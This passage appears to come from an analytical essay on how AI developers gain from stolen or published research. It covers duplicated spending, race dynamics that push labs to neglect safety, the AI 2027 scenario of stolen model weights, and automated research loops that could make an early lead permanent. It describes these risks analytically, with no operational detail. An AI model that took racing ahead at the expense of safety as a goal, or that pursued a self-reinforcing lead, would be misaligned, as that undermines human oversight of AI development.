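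Theft also puts the thief ahead of other followers, who must still do the work themselves. If ten followers would each spend $50 million rediscovering a method, theft by one of them saves at most $50 million, while publication could save $500 million. A developer that publishes gives up part of its lead, but it may benefit from improvements that others make, and its researchers get credit. A developer that shares willingly can also answer questions, which a thief usually can't ask.

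Two companies that cooperate can avoid duplicate experiments without building the same product. If two companies each spent what OpenAI spent in 2024, $4.5 billion on exploration and $0.5 billion on final runs, they would spend $10 billion in total working separately. If all their exploration were identical, sharing it would cut the total to $5.5 billion, a saving of 45%. If only half of it overlapped, they would save $2.25 billion, or 22.5%. A fully joint project that trains one set of models would save another $0.5 billion.

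Some duplication is useful, however, as it was for the two Soviet hydrogen bomb groups. If two approaches each have an independent 50% chance of working and two companies try different ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. If both companies try the same approach, the chance is 50%, unless their combined effort makes that approach more likely to work. Shared knowledge can also spread mistakes, such as the inefficient model size that Meta copied from GPT-3.

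Transferred knowledge may also affect safety. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his argument that when several projects are close together and the winner gets most of the benefits, each has a reason to neglect safety to finish first. Knowledge that helps followers catch up could therefore add to the pressure to neglect safety, whether they steal it or read it in a journal. Sharing knowledge about how to make AI safe is less of a problem because it does little to help a rival finish first.

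Members of a joint project have no reason to race each other, although they may still race outsiders. Hanson also suggested weaker arrangements, such as sharing information, or buying shares in rival projects so that the losers get some of the winner's profits. He thought distrust would be the main obstacle. A leader has to believe that its partner will share its own best methods, and neither can easily check what the other has held back.

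In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario of a future with theft and very little trust, along with a supporting security forecast. In the scenario, Chinese spies regularly obtain algorithmic secrets from the leading American company, and in early 2027 they steal the weights of one of its best models. The theft speeds up Chinese research, but the Chinese project has fewer chips and stays slightly behind. The scenario assumes that a steady supply of stolen insights keeps the follower close, which is plausible given the measured lags, but it provides no evidence of how much actual thefts save.

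### What automated research changes

AI agents now do a substantial part of the work that a recipient of design knowledge would need to do. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

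AI agents could help followers a lot. A company without staff who can spot a failing run may soon be able to rent agents with much of that skill. Agents can also make it easier to learn and apply what others have discovered. If agents can rediscover the leader's methods within a few weeks, stolen or published insights will be worth much less.

But a follower needs compute to run the agents. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. For 400 researchers that would be $240 million a year, more than the cost of all Z.ai's research compute from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. OpenAI pays less than list price to use its own models, but a rival buying access to them has to pay the list price.

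The leader may also have better agents than anyone else can buy. If a follower had to rely on models seven months behind OpenAI's, its agents would complete about 23% of these tasks instead of 46%, going by OpenAI's progress between March and October. The follower could reduce this disadvantage by using the best public models, but not if the leader kept its strongest models for internal research. Secrecy would also prevent followers from distilling those models or learning from a public demonstration of what they can do. Epoch AI expects that automated research could widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in compute stays the same.

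RAND describes a similar process for whole economies in a report on what it calls "decisive economic advantage". Companies that use better AI earn more revenue, which they can reinvest in still better AI. If this loop is strong enough, an early lead becomes essentially permanent.

Yudkowsky gave a simple mathematical example of such a loop in 2008. He imagined researchers who run on the computers they design, so that every improvement in the computers also speeds up the research. With computer speed growing exponentially in the time the researchers experience, their speed in ordinary time is proportional to

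1 ÷ (C − t)

where t is the date and C is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. He stressed that the example was unrealistic, and physical limits would stop the growth well before then. But it shows why a constant lag can become more important. If a follower is on the same path seven months later, the leader works 1.3 times as fast when it is 24 months from C, since 31 ÷ 24 is 1.3. One month from C, it works eight times as fast. The follower hasn't fallen any further behind in months.

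Actual research is unlikely to accelerate that sharply, because experiments take time and need chips. To test for a strong loop, Yudkowsky asked how much progress would speed up if researchers suddenly received much better computers. For AI, one could ask how much faster a company's models would improve if it received agents from a year in the future. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two- to four-hour tasks in October, so people remain a bottleneck. If every task took equally long and the agents completed 46% of them instantly, the work would go at most 1.85 times as fast.

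Faster progress would also reduce the value of a transferred insight. If automation raised g from 3 to 10, a multiplier of 2 would be worth 3.6 months instead of 7.6. A follower that needed three months to train a new model would then gain very little by copying the insight after release. It would gain more by stealing the insight earlier or by obtaining methods for improving models it already has.
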